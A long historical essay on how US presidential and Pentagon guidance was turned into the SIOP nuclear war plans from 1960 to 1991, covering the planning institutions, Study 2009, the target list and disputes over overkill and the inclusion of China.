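# How Presidential Guidance Became Nuclear War Plans: The SIOP, 1960–1991, and What It Suggests for Plans Written by AI

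## What the SIOP was and who wrote the instructions for it

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the United States' plan for using its strategic bombers and missiles in a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The Eisenhower administration approved the first version in December 1960, and a military staff in Omaha, Nebraska, produced new versions until the end of the Cold War. The SIOP was the first plan to put the nuclear forces of the separate armed services on one timetable.

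A president who decided on nuclear war could choose among attacks for which this staff had already fixed the targets, weapons, routes and times. Each bomber flight or missile launch (a "sortie") had a strike timing sheet, which specified how and when the weapon would reach its target without being caught in the explosion of another American weapon. William Burr of the National Security Archive concludes in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) that the first SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets. To start the plan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff would declare an execution hour, from which all the strike forces would time their attacks.

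SIOP-62, the plan for fiscal year 1962, gave the president little choice. It had 16 options, but they differed only in the warning time available. Under option 1 the forces on alert launched immediately, while option 16 assumed 28 hours to launch the entire force. From SIOP-63 onward, an "option" meant a prepared attack with its own objectives, which the president could order separately from the others. SIOP-63 had only five options, but they gave the president more choice than the 16 in SIOP-62. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), the staff's official history of SIOP-63, notes the change of meaning in a footnote.

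### The institutions

The decision to use nuclear weapons belonged to the president, with one exception. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that in 1959 Eisenhower approved secret instructions that let military commanders use the weapons if the United States was under attack and they could not reach him. Kennedy left these instructions in place, and Johnson revised them. Below the president and the Secretary of Defense were the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services under a chairman. They wrote instructions for the planners with the help of a Joint Staff. The forces belonged to large commands, each under a commander-in-chief. The most important command for the SIOP was Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles. The Atlantic and Pacific commands had the missile submarines.

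*Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the size of these forces at the end of the period. The land-based missiles could carry 2,450 warheads, the submarine-launched missiles 5,056, and the bombers 5,820 bombs and warheads. Each commander-in-chief decided every year how much of his force to commit to the SIOP. He also decided how many weapons to keep on alert, and the Joint Chiefs reviewed the figures.

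The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS) wrote the plan at SAC headquarters. Its director was SAC's commander, at first General Thomas Power, so the man who commanded most of the weapons also directed the staff that chose their targets. The staff grew to 302 people in the rush to finish the first plan. Power then cut it to 186, with 129 from the Air Force and 57 from the other services. One division kept the target list and another assigned forces to the targets. A Policy Committee with representatives from the other commands and services settled the planning assumptions, and the director decided when its members disagreed.

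### The planners' terms

A designated ground zero, or DGZ, is a weapon's aiming point (GAO writes "desired ground zero"). One DGZ may cover several installations close together. Damage expectancy is the calculated probability that a target suffers a stated level of damage, allowing for weapons that fail or that the enemy shoots down. Assurance of delivery is only the probability that at least the required weapon reaches its release point. To raise either probability, a planner has to send more weapons. Critics called the result overkill, meaning more destruction than the stated purpose needs.

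Counterforce means attacking the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear forces. An urban-industrial target is a city or industrial complex that planners chose for its economic or social value. The alert force consisted of the bombers and missiles that could leave within minutes, while the full committed force needed hours of preparation. The type of warning determined which force a president could use. Strategic warning gave time to prepare the full force before the enemy struck, while tactical warning left only a short time to react to a surprise attack. Preemption meant striking first on strategic warning, and under the staff's glossary, that warning had to be "unequivocal".

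A withhold is a prepared instruction to leave a country, a city or a class of targets out of an attack. A limited nuclear option is a prepared attack that uses few weapons, meant to signal restraint and leave room to stop the war. Assured destruction is the ability to destroy set shares of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing a first strike. The Pentagon of the 1960s used it more to judge how many weapons to buy than to choose targets.

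### From a directive to a war plan

GAO describes four steps between the president and the finished plan. A new administration usually began with a policy study coordinated by the National Security Council, and the president then signed a directive. These directives were broad and changed slowly. The one in force in 1991 was Reagan's, from November 1981, and officials told GAO that George H. W. Bush had reaffirmed it soon after taking office in 1989. It required a range of attack options, a secure reserve force for use after the first exchange, and command and communications systems that could survive an attack. It also set general objectives and named four broad target categories: nuclear forces, military and political leadership, other military forces, and the industry and economy that support a war. GAO's list of its contents includes no damage percentages or numbers of weapons.

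The Secretary of Defense then turned the policy into targeting instructions by issuing the Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons (NUWEP), which ran to between fourteen and twenty pages. His International Security Policy office drafted it with the Joint Staff. NUWEP stated the purpose of each kind of attack and defined which types of installation belonged in a category, such as which industries were "war-supporting". It set constraints, such as limits on damage around a target, which could keep even an important installation off the list for a given attack. It also told planners what they must not assume, such as perfect communications. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs concurred in NUWEP but did not sign it. If he and the civilians still disagreed, the Secretary received a memorandum saying so before he approved the text, and the president was told of any significant change.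 The drafters also asked the JSTPS beforehand how it would interpret new wording and how the wording would affect the plan. This helped prevent misunderstanding, but it also gave the planners an early say in their own instructions.

At the third step the guidance grew to about 250 pages. The Joint Staff, working with the staffs of the commands and services, wrote the Chairman's detailed instructions as Annex C of the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan. Annex C specified how many major and small attack options the JSTPS had to prepare, what each should accomplish and in what circumstances a president might use it. It also introduced the damage criteria, the levels of destruction that planners were to aim for. These criteria governed the weight of an attack, and they entered the guidance in a military document two steps below the president.

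The JSTPS received Annex C from above and the list of available forces, with estimates of their reliability, from the commands. The staff took about 18 months to develop a plan from these, and a new SIOP came into force every 1 October. They selected installations from an inventory that the Defense Intelligence Agency managed, grouped them under aiming points and allocated weapons. They then routed and timed the sorties so that they did not interfere with one another, and calculated the expected damage.

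Officials outside the JSTPS had two chances to check this work. Partway through, the JSTPS briefed the Joint Staff and the Secretary's policy staff on the targets and aiming points it had chosen. At the end, it presented the plan to the Joint Staff and then to the Chairman, who approved it. The civilians who had drafted NUWEP received a summary presentation and reviewed it for compliance with the guidance. An official told GAO that the president had received briefings on the SIOP in 1989 and 1990.

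Accounts differ on how well the checks worked. GAO reported that the Secretary's office exercised oversight "on a regular basis", but its auditors relied on interviews, manuals and an overview briefing. The Defense Department did not let them see the policy documents or the details of the plans, and GAO acknowledged that this limited its ability to verify the officials' description. According to Burr, nobody outside the JSTPS was assigned to compare the plans with presidential guidance, civilians gained some control only in the mid-1980s, and thorough civilian review came after the Cold War had ended. The two accounts partly describe different years. GAO was writing just after a major review of the targeting process, so it is safest to read its description as an account of how the chain was meant to work around 1990.

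According to GAO, the same four basic steps had existed since 1960, but the documents of the 1960s had different names and fewer layers. The planners' main instruction then was the National Strategic Targeting and Attack Policy (NSTAP), which the Joint Chiefs agreed on in August 1960. It covered objectives, damage criteria and the required assurance of delivery, which were later split between NUWEP and Annex C. The Joint Chiefs were responsible for the NSTAP and also reviewed the resulting plan. The Secretary's own document, NUWEP, dates only from 1974.

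### Secrecy and the surviving evidence

The makers of the first SIOP created a category for it, Extremely Sensitive Information (ESI), on top of its Top Secret classification. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, thought it possible that no civilian official had ever seen the plan itself. That fits the early decades better than the last one, since Burr later described how a group of Pentagon civilians obtained the targeting data in the mid-1980s.

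Later rules give an idea of how SIOP material was handled. The U.S. Air Force's *Safeguarding the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP)* (1994) divided the material into numbered categories, each with its own access rules. Holders had to store it apart from other secret papers and distribute it only to people on an access list. Every January, the major commands reported how many people they had cleared for it. The successor category is called Nuclear Command and Control ESI. According to the summary in GlobalSpec's catalogue, the Navy's instruction for this category still covers material from the SIOP years.

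Secrecy also restricted who could test the plan. In August 1961 Power learned that civilian organisations had taken part in a Navy war game of SIOP-62. He stopped the manual war games that his own staff played in opposing teams, and had the information from them destroyed. A new war-gaming group under the Joint Chiefs asked for that information in November, but none was left.

The government has never declassified a SIOP. Historians work from guidance papers, staff histories, briefings and memoirs, and their access to these has been erratic. In the summer of 1981 the Navy opened the papers of Admiral Arleigh Burke, who was Chief of Naval Operations when the first SIOP was written. Two doctoral students, David Rosenberg and Fred Kaplan, took notes from the papers, and soon afterwards the Navy classified them again. Both published major accounts in 1983, but for more than a decade other scholars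 could not check them against the originals. The Defense Department released the objectives of the NSTAP in one document around 2000, then withheld the same information from another in 2004. A 1961 Joint Chiefs' report with casualty estimates for SIOP-62 was posted online and later removed. Burr thinks this was probably at the Defense Department's request.

The best inside source for the early years is the pair of staff histories of SIOP-62 and SIOP-63, which the National Security Archive obtained after repeated requests and appeals. They show the planners' procedures and quarrels in detail, but SAC's own historians wrote them, and the SIOP-63 volume, though itself Top Secret, had to omit all ESI. For the 1970s and 1980s, the government has released much of the presidential guidance, but Burr's account of how the plans departed from it rests largely on General George Lee Butler's memoir and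 a contribution to it by Frank Miller, a Pentagon official who helped change the plans. Both men had direct knowledge, but they also had a stake in how the story of the reform was told.

### Plans and directives, 1960–1991

The dates come from Burr, Strategic Air Command and GAO. GAO does not give a number for Reagan's 1981 directive, but it is evidently the one Burr lists as NSDD 13.

- **August 1960:** the Joint Chiefs agree on the NSTAP.
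- **December 1960:** the Eisenhower administration approves SIOP-62, which takes effect on 1 April 1961.
- **October 1961:** the Joint Chiefs issue new guidance for SIOP-63.
- **August 1962:** SIOP-63 takes effect.
- **January 1974:** Nixon signs National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 242.
- **1974:** Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger issues the first NUWEP.
- **Early 1976:** SIOP-5 takes effect.
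- **July 1980:** Carter signs Presidential Directive (PD) 59; a new NUWEP follows within months.
- **November 1981:** Reagan issues National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 13 on nuclear employment.
- **Spring 1982:** NSDD 32 sets out national security strategy, including nuclear strategy.
- **1986:** NSDD 238 replaces it.
- **October 1987:** Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger signs a new NUWEP.
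- **November 1989:** the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs begin a major review of SIOP targeting.
- **May 1991:** the review ends, with significant changes to the guidance.

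## How the first integrated plan was made in 1960

The guidance behind SIOP-62 goes back to a complaint from Eisenhower. On 20 November 1958 the National Security Council heard the annual report of its Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which estimated what a nuclear war would do to both sides. In that year's scenario the Soviet Union attacked by surprise in mid-1961. In the previous report, the American retaliation had mainly hit military targets. For 1958 Eisenhower had asked the subcommittee's staff to concentrate on paralysing the Soviet nation, so they targeted every Soviet city with more than 25,000 people.

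The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) show that Eisenhower thought this excessive. He remembered when the military had thought a much shorter list of targets was enough. He said the attack in the report would have destroyed the Soviet will to fight within thirty hours, so nobody could go on to require "100 per cent pulverization". He wanted to go back to targets whose destruction would "most economically" paralyse the country. Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy pointed out that dispersed and hardened missile sites might still be able to fire after the cities were destroyed.

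At the end of the meeting, Eisenhower approved a study comparing how well two kinds of retaliation would deter an attack. Gordon Gray, his assistant for national security, had brought the proposal for it to the meeting. One kind would hit mainly military targets, and the other an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets. The staff later added a third, retaliation mainly against cities and industry.

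### Study 2009 and the meaning of "prevail"

The result was Study No. 2009, directed by Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for Kennedy, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), summarises its terms and conclusions. Hickey's staff had to find the minimum number of targets that American forces had to be able to destroy in order to "prevail" in a general war in 1963. The word "minimum" reflected Eisenhower's wish for economy, but victory was a more demanding aim than paralysis. The staff concluded that attacking only military or only urban-industrial targets had shortcomings, but that a successful attack on the optimum mix of the two should allow the United States to prevail. They also concluded that the forces already planned for 1963 could carry out this attack with an assurance of delivery between 75 and 90 percent.

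No copy of the study has surfaced. Burr relies on the diary of George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, for what "prevail" meant in practice. According to Kistiakowsky, prevailing required killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. About 100 cities would each receive at least a megaton and be totally destroyed.

Eisenhower considered the study at a restricted meeting on 12 February 1960. Nobody took minutes, and Kistiakowsky's diary is again the only known account. General Nathan Twining, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had recommended the optimum mix. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, objected to the overkill. Eisenhower shared Burke's concern but approved the optimum mix, with a minimum assurance of delivery of 75 percent and no maximum, and sent the study to the Joint Chiefs as a basis for planning.

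The objectives changed again when the approval was turned into the NSTAP, the planners' main instruction. Thomas Gates, McElroy's successor as Secretary of Defense, sent a draft to the White House the day before a decisive meeting in August 1960. *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* proposed destroying the major urban-industrial centres "to the extent necessary to paralyze" the economy of the Soviet Union and its allies. The final policy, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff described it to Kennedy, instead called for attacking those centres to achieve the general level of destruction indicated in Study 2009. Planners could in principle have met the draft's aim with a smaller attack, but the final wording specified how much to destroy. This removed the last trace of Eisenhower's original request from the objectives. The surviving papers do not explain the change.

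### Who should write the plan

By the late 1950s the nuclear stockpile was large enough for commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific to make their own long target lists. An analysis in March 1960 found that SAC planned about half of the firmly scheduled strikes and the other commanders planned the rest, often against the same targets. The commands compared their plans at conferences and ran coordination centres in England and Hawaii, but they had nobody to settle their disagreements.

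Twining proposed a remedy in a memorandum of 17 August 1959. He wanted a national strategic target list and a single integrated operational plan. The plan would be prepared in advance so that the forces could carry it out almost automatically, with little need to communicate after the war began. He thought SAC's commander should write it because SAC ran most of the forces. He also thought winning a general war was so important that any error should be "on the safe side", by which he meant a heavy attack. A week later he sent the other chiefs eighteen questions about targeting, including who should make the policy, who should write the plan and whether the country needed a single strategic command.

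The Air Force supported him. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps feared that a single plan would lead to a single command. The Navy had the most to lose because its first Polaris missile submarines were about to enter service, and its officers believed that SAC wanted control of them. Gerry Miller, a Navy planner whom Burke later sent to Omaha, describes this suspicion in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (1986). His interviewer pointed out that an Air Force officer who worked on the proposal had denied that its aim was to control the submarines. Miller himself thought that the old system of coordination was poor and that SAC's targeting methods were far more professional than the Navy's.

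In a reply to Twining dated 30 September 1959, Burke objected to a single preconceived plan partly because it would give up the flexibility of having several commanders carry out their own strikes. He reluctantly accepted an integrated plan on condition that the Joint Chiefs had final approval and that all the commanders took part. He also wanted to establish "how much is enough" before anyone calculated the forces required.

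The chiefs remained divided for nearly a year. The Air Force eventually gave up on a unified command and asked for SAC's commander to become a "Strategic Targeting Authority". Gates told Eisenhower that he had held fifteen meetings with the Joint Chiefs on the subject, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Eisenhower suggested giving the chiefs six months to produce an integrated plan and replacing all of them if they failed. Gates replied that only SAC had the staff and the computers for the work, and that it could act as the Joint Chiefs' agent. He had told the Army and Navy that if SAC then took over the chiefs' functions, it would be the chiefs' own fault.

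### The meeting of 11 August 1960

Burke asked to put his objections to the president in person. His notes of the two-hour meeting, published by the State Department as *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, are frank and partisan. Eisenhower thought the dispute was procedural. Everybody agreed that there should be one plan for the commanders to follow, and the Joint Chiefs could check the result, so he cared little who wrote it.

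Burke disputed this point. He said SAC and the Joint Staff would produce completely different target lists and plans. He argued that if the Joint Chiefs' organisation could not write the plan, it would have great difficulty checking one, especially in a hurry. He suspected that Gates expected a short target list and a simple plan, and that SAC would deliver something very different. Twining answered that the Navy would wreck the scheme unless the president made an irrevocable decision at once.

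Eisenhower decided on a trial. SAC's commander, with a joint staff and help from the other commands, would draw up a target list and a plan by mid-November or early December. The Joint Chiefs and the services could then analyse both and bring any remaining disagreement back to Eisenhower. Burke feared from the start that Gates and Twining would treat the trial as permanent.

Four days later Burke told Gates that he disagreed completely with the decision but that the Navy would support it. *Memorandum for the Record* (Burke, 1960) gives both men's reasons. Burke wanted the Joint Chiefs to have all the raw data because he thought a target list nobody had examined could change weapon requirements, force levels and the whole defence budget. Gates thought the arrangement would let the Joint Chiefs "get hold of SAC" and protect the Navy against a later administration that might put its submarines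 under an Air Force commander. He also said he disliked what General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, had done so far and would tell him so.

Within two weeks of the meeting, the Joint Chiefs had agreed on the NSTAP and appointed Power Director of Strategic Target Planning. An earlier draft of the policy had ranked the target categories, with nuclear forces first. According to Burr, the final version had no ranking, probably because the chiefs preferred to leave that to the planners.

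### From the policy to a plan

Miller received a call on a Thursday morning in August telling him to move to Omaha by Sunday afternoon. He thought SAC was expecting five or six naval officers. Burke sent about 25 on the first plane and eventually about 40. Miller took the guidance with him and found that it specified the task but not how to carry it out, so one of the new staff's first jobs was to interpret it.

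The staff's Policy Committee approved the working rules for SIOP-62 on 14 September. Blouin and Ingelido (1960) circulated the minutes in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. Planners would assign every force available at any time during 1961 to one common set of targets, chosen because they would be important whether the United States struck first or retaliated. The alert force came first, because it might be all that survived a surprise attack. The other committed forces, called the follow-on force, would then make strikes on the alert force's targets more reliable and "expand the target coverage to lesser priority targets".

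One of the committee's objectives was to use only as many weapons as the desired damage required, but the rule for the follow-on force made this a weak limit. Once the alert force had covered the most important targets, planners used the remaining weapons to raise the odds of damaging those targets or to add others to the list. They had to reach a minimum assurance but were not instructed to leave any weapons unassigned once they had reached it.

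Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders went to Omaha on 1 and 2 December to review the plan. Burke, in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, told his admirals that there had been "great pressure to approve". The conferees approved the plan based on Power's presentation, without studying the plan itself, and the target list would not be available for several more days. Air Force officers held every key post on the staff except deputy director, and almost all of them also had jobs at SAC. Burke thought the approval justified, because naval officers had worked on the plan and all the commanders considered it better than what they had before. But the conferees approved it without the full analysis that Eisenhower had promised in August.

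### The size of SIOP-62

The published counts differ because the planners kept revising the plan and because some documents describe only the alert force. In the table, "targets" means aiming points.

| Date | Alert force | Full force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 1960 | 1,459 weapons on 654 targets | no figure | Burr |
| 18 January 1961 | about 1,450 weapons | about 3,400 weapons | Burr |
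| 28 April 1961 | 1,706 weapons on 725 targets | 3,240 weapons on 1,060 targets | Burr |
| 13 September 1961 | 1,685 weapons | 3,267 weapons on 1,060 targets | Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The October figures come from a progress report written while the staff was still drafting the plan. The April figures, which historians usually quote, date from a few weeks after the plan took effect. One reason for revising the plan that spring was SAC's decision to keep half of its bombers on ground alert, which enlarged the alert force. *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (Burr, 2007) reports that the staff's official history gives another total, 1,043 aiming points, of which 706 were in the Soviet Union.

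In the April version, the full force had 1,534 more weapons than the alert force but only 335 more aiming points. This fits the September rules, under which the later forces added some places to the list and struck others again.

The historians Rosenberg and Kaplan found estimates of these weapons' effects in Burke's papers. The alert force alone carried about 2,100 megatons and would have killed 175 million people in the Soviet Union and China. The full force carried 7,847 megatons, by Kaplan's account, and would have killed 285 million and injured 40 million more.

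These figures are probably too low, because the planners treated blast as the main effect of a nuclear weapon and so seriously underestimated deaths from mass fires. They are also hard to check, since in 2004 Burr knew of no released document that gave the plan's explosive yield or death toll. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) later published another set of official estimates, from a June 1961 Joint Chiefs' report on the Berlin crisis. It gives 108 million Soviet deaths, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish. The Soviet and Chinese deaths add up to 212 million, about 70 million fewer than the historians' total for the full force. Both sets of estimates support a toll in the hundreds of millions, but the exact number is uncertain.

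### Sixteen options for launching one attack

SIOP-62 had 16 options because the committee decided to plan for different amounts of warning. Each option included the weapons that would be ready by a given time and adjusted the schedule to fit them. By September 1961 the number of options had fallen to 14. Option 1 called for launching 1,004 bombers and missiles immediately. Option 7 had 1,658 ready after six hours of preparation, and option 14, which assumed at least 14 hours, had all 2,244.

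A president who moved from option 1 to option 14 would therefore have been choosing a larger attack for the same purpose. No option was designed, for example, to destroy only the Soviet nuclear forces or to strike a few targets and pause. Miller argued in 1986 that critics were wrong to call the first SIOP a single all-out attack, since it had "a considerable number" of options. He was right about the number, but the critics wanted options with different aims.

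The plan also let the president order it in retaliation or as a preemptive strike, and the missiles had alternate targets for the two cases. He could spare the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, except for their air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that he could also forbid direct attacks on cities, although the planners had not designed the plan for this. They warned him of "grave risks" if he ordered only part of it.

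### Decker's objection and the planners' reply

On 17 January 1961, General George Decker, the Army Chief of Staff, sent the Joint Chiefs his criticism of SIOP-62, which he called a "capabilities plan". A capabilities plan begins with the available weapons and finds targets for them, so it grows whenever the arsenal does, even if the purpose of the war stays the same. A planner who begins with an objective instead works out which targets matter and how many weapons they need, and may have weapons left over. Decker thought that with more precise objectives, the same effort or less would do more to reduce the enemy's ability to make war.

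Vice Admiral Fitzhugh Lee, the acting head of the Atlantic Command, similarly concluded that a strike by the full force went beyond the objectives in the NSTAP. He asked the Joint Chiefs to define the essential task the forces had to accomplish if deterrence failed. Other commanders objected to the damage criteria, and the commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan would attack China even if China was not at war.

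The September rules support Decker, but they suggest that Omaha was only partly to blame. Burke acknowledged that using every committed weapon was "entirely within the ground rules" given to Power, but questioned whether the initial attack needed all of them. The draft directive that Gates took to Eisenhower called for a "minimum" list of targets, which meant an objectives plan. But it also required the director to determine which targets to attack based on the "capabilities and limitations of committed forces", which meant a capabilities plan. Miller told critics of overkill that they should get the president to change the guidance. He had a point, although the guidance left more to the planners than he implied.

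The JSTPS replied that the plan worked only as a whole, and the Joint Chiefs repeated this when they briefed Kennedy in September 1961. The first weapons to arrive would destroy air defences and open corridors for the bombers behind them, so removing some strikes would endanger others. The staff had no quick way to rework the plan once the order had gone out, and forces held back might not survive to be used later. They added that about 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military and that many of these were close to cities. An attack on military targets alone would still kill many millions through fallout, and the Soviet leaders might not be able to tell it from a total attack.

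The argument about corridors is a good reason not to remove strikes from this plan at the last moment, but it does not show that the plan had to be so large, or that the staff could not have prepared a smaller attack in advance with its own routes and timing. The Joint Chiefs objected to preparing a smaller attack on the grounds that a country under nuclear attack would need a simple response and that too many options would cause confusion. This objection applied mainly to retaliation after a surprise attack. It was weaker for a preemptive strike, or for any war that began with hours of warning, when SIOP-62 would have used the most weapons.

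## How the target list was built, and why China and Eastern Europe were on it

Planners assigned every weapon in SIOP-62 to a target on one list, the National Strategic Target List. How they chose those targets therefore affected both the size of the attack and the number of countries it would hit.

### From catalogue to aiming point

The planners started with the Bombing Encyclopedia, an American intelligence catalogue of more than 80,000 possible targets, far more than they could attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the planners had reduced these to 3,729 installations they considered essential to attack, and had covered them with 1,060 aiming points. On average, each aiming point covered three or four installations.

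Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63 describes the steps in more detail. By 1962 the planners were working from a shorter inventory of some 12,000 installations of tactical or strategic value, which the Air Force prepared with the Army and Navy. The planners selected those that were strategically significant and met the criteria in their guidance, and stored the details on computer tape. They then gave each one a value based on its importance to the plan's objectives.

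A computer next grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands", which could each include an air base, a headquarters and several factories. It then looked for the smallest number of aiming points that would meet the damage criteria. Stricter criteria could therefore lengthen the list of aiming points even if the number of installations stayed the same. Finally, the planners tentatively assigned one weapon to each point and worked out its effects. They considered how vulnerable the target was, how much ground it covered, how much damage the weapon could do to nearby cities, and how much fallout would reach friendly countries.

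Grouping saved the most weapons in cities, where installations stand close together. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives figures for the preemptive attacks in the 1971 plan. Attacking high-level command centres and the nuclear forces outside cities took about 3,200 weapons for 1,700 installations. Adding the other military targets outside cities took 300 more weapons for 500 more installations. Adding the urban targets took another 700 weapons but covered 4,300 more installations.

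Planners selected installations by category, so whenever intelligence officers found another bomber base or missile site, it became a candidate for attack. Grouping did not limit these additions to the list. In October 1960 the staff could not plan strikes on Soviet intercontinental missile bases because nobody in Washington knew where they were. This changed within a year. In May 1962, a month after assigning most of the forces, the SIOP-63 planners were still learning of new high-priority installations.

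A SAC study of targets for 1959 shows how long a target list built by category could become. Burr (2015) reports that it included more than 1,100 airfields in the Soviet bloc. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *1950s nuclear target list offers chilling insight* (2015), the study had 179 aiming points in Moscow, 145 in Leningrad and 91 in East Berlin. Many were factories or government buildings, with labels such as "Agricultural Equipment". One in each city was labeled only "Population".

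### The three parts of the 1960 list

Burr describes three groups of targets on the list for SIOP-62. The first was the "minimum" list, the installations the forces had to destroy to meet the objectives in the NSTAP. In November 1960 it had 750 aiming points and included nuclear forces, government and military headquarters, and urban-industrial targets. Burke, relying on naval intelligence estimates, thought even this list was too long.

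The second group was the air defences on the bombers' routes, from the edge of the bloc inwards. A single important target deep inside the Soviet Union could therefore add several others to the list, in countries along the way.

The third group was "other targets" of value and opportunity. Burke told his admirals in December 1960 that some targets beyond the minimum list were ones that theatre commanders, such as those in Europe and the Pacific, needed to destroy to protect their own forces. This gave every command a way to add targets.

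By April 1961 the full force had 1,060 aiming points, about 310 more than the minimum list of the previous November. Air defences seem to explain little of the increase, since Burr gives 41 defence targets for the alert force and 25 purely defensive ones for the full force. Planners probably made most of the additions in the third group, where they could keep adding targets as long as they had weapons. The comparison is rough, because the staff revised the list between the two dates and some air defences shared an aiming point with other targets.

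The Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961 on the Berlin crisis supports this reading. Unredacted summarises the target list as having 983 installations in the "nuclear threat" category, but these included reserve airfields and air depots. The planners left 230 airfields to the full force, which suggests that they did not consider those airfields urgent. The list also had 103 government control centres and almost every Soviet city with at least 50,000 people. Less than three years earlier, Eisenhower had objected to a study that targeted every Soviet city above 25,000. The planners had since raised the threshold, but the list was still longer than the short one he remembered.

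### Growth after 1961

The largest attack in the 1971 plan covered about 6,500 installations, roughly three quarters more than the 3,729 in SIOP-62. The number of weapons grew more slowly, from 3,267 to about 4,200. Planners covered more installations with each weapon, so the larger arsenal alone does not explain the longer list.

The exact increase is uncertain because the counts come from different documents. Rosenberg found about 2,600 separate installations in SIOP-62, chosen from a database of 4,100. Using his figure would make the later growth even larger. The 1971 figures also predate the guidance of 1974 and 1980, so they do not include the list's growth under later plans.

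Later changes in policy gave planners little reason to drop a whole category of targets. Reagan's 1981 directive still covered industry and leadership as well as military forces. The staff also kept revising the plan. Strategic Air Command's history for January 1975 to September 1978 covers four versions: the last revision of SIOP-4 in that period, SIOP-5, and two revisions of SIOP-5.

### What "as necessary" meant

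Eisenhower approved a policy on which countries to attack more than a year before the staff in Omaha existed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 399th Meeting of the National Security Council* records how he and his advisers settled it in March 1959, while discussing NSC 5904, a draft statement of American policy in the event of war. The diplomats wanted to remove the words "with the Sino-Soviet Bloc" from the title of its section on general war, because a war with the Soviet Union might not include China.

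Gordon Gray had understood from earlier meetings that China would inevitably be involved. Eisenhower disagreed, saying the United States had to be prepared to attack China but would not do so automatically if China could stay out of the fighting. He cited as a precedent the long delay before the Soviet Union joined the war against Japan. He put the Soviet Union's European allies in a special category. American forces might have to hit selected targets there, but he hoped to do no more damage than necessary.

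The military expected a different war, in which the Soviet Union and China would fight together. In comments on the draft, which the State Department also published, it called this "almost a certainty". It also recommended deleting a qualifying phrase from one paragraph because the phrase was unnecessary and weakened the guidance.

The approved version, NSC 5904/1, kept the condition in its seventh paragraph, which allowed "all requisite force" against selected targets in the Soviet Union and force "as necessary" in China and the other bloc countries. For the other bloc countries, the paragraph referred to military targets. Attacks there were to avoid non-military destruction as far as military objectives permitted, on the assumption that the people were not responsible for their governments' actions. Christian Herter, speaking for the State Department, had insisted that this paragraph be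 the controlling guidance, and a footnote made it so.

The phrase left a lot open to interpretation. At the same meeting, Eisenhower said his aim regarding China was to avoid a fresh Chinese attack after the United States had defeated the Soviet Union. A military planner could read that as a reason to strike China at the start, while American forces were intact. But this reading is hard to reconcile with his statement that he would not attack China automatically. He seems to have wanted to wait until war came to decide whether to attack China, and he warned his advisers against making too many detailed plans.

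The SIOP-62 planners had to decide months in advance which weapon would go to which place, so they could not schedule a strike "as necessary". They could preserve the president's condition only by preparing a version of the attack that left out China or a particular Eastern European country. The NSTAP of August 1960 did not require them to do this. Its objectives referred to the nuclear forces, government controls and cities of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", as if the bloc were one enemy.

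Eisenhower was partly responsible for this. According to Kistiakowsky, prevailing as Study 2009 defined it involved killing about 100 million Chinese. When Eisenhower accepted the study as a basis for planning, he approved a standard for victory that included an attack on China, although his earlier policy had made such an attack conditional. The surviving records do not show that anyone pointed out the conflict to him before the staff wrote the plan.

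The Joint Chiefs did keep the assumption that Eastern Europeans were not responsible for their governments, and used it to justify limits on fallout in those countries. They told Kennedy they wanted to avoid alienating "potentially friendly populations". The planners therefore tried to have fewer weapons explode at ground level there, since ground bursts produce the most local fallout, but they kept the countries on the target list. Whether SIOP-62 stayed within the limits is unclear. According to Burr, the staff's history of SIOP-62 says the radiation would have exceeded them, while the history of SIOP-63 says the earlier plan had stayed within them.

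### Shoup's protest

Almost a third of SIOP-62's aiming points, 337 of the 1,043 in the staff history, were in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. The breakdown by country was still secret when Burr wrote about it in 2009.

General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to the plan's inclusion of China. The best-known account is in Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), which draws on interviews. In Burr's retelling, Shoup noticed a chart showing tens of millions of Chinese deaths. At the closing meeting, he asked General Power whether the plan had an option to leave China out if Beijing was not fighting. Power reportedly hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan that "kills millions of Chinese when it isn't even their war" was not a good plan. No official record of the exchange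 has surfaced, so the exact words are uncertain.

Shoup's written protest of February 1961 is firmer evidence. He told the other chiefs that the plan was inconsistent with NSC 5904/1 because it did not distinguish between the Soviet Union, China and the rest of the bloc, and instead required "the attack of a single list of Sino-Soviet countries". He acknowledged that the plan's execution procedures mentioned withholding strikes, but he did not think they were effective enough. He wanted "precise provisions" that would make withholding routine.

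The planners included the whole bloc for three main reasons. They expected the Soviet Union and China to fight as allies, their bombers had to get past air defences on their routes, and they thought that removing parts of the attack would disrupt the rest.

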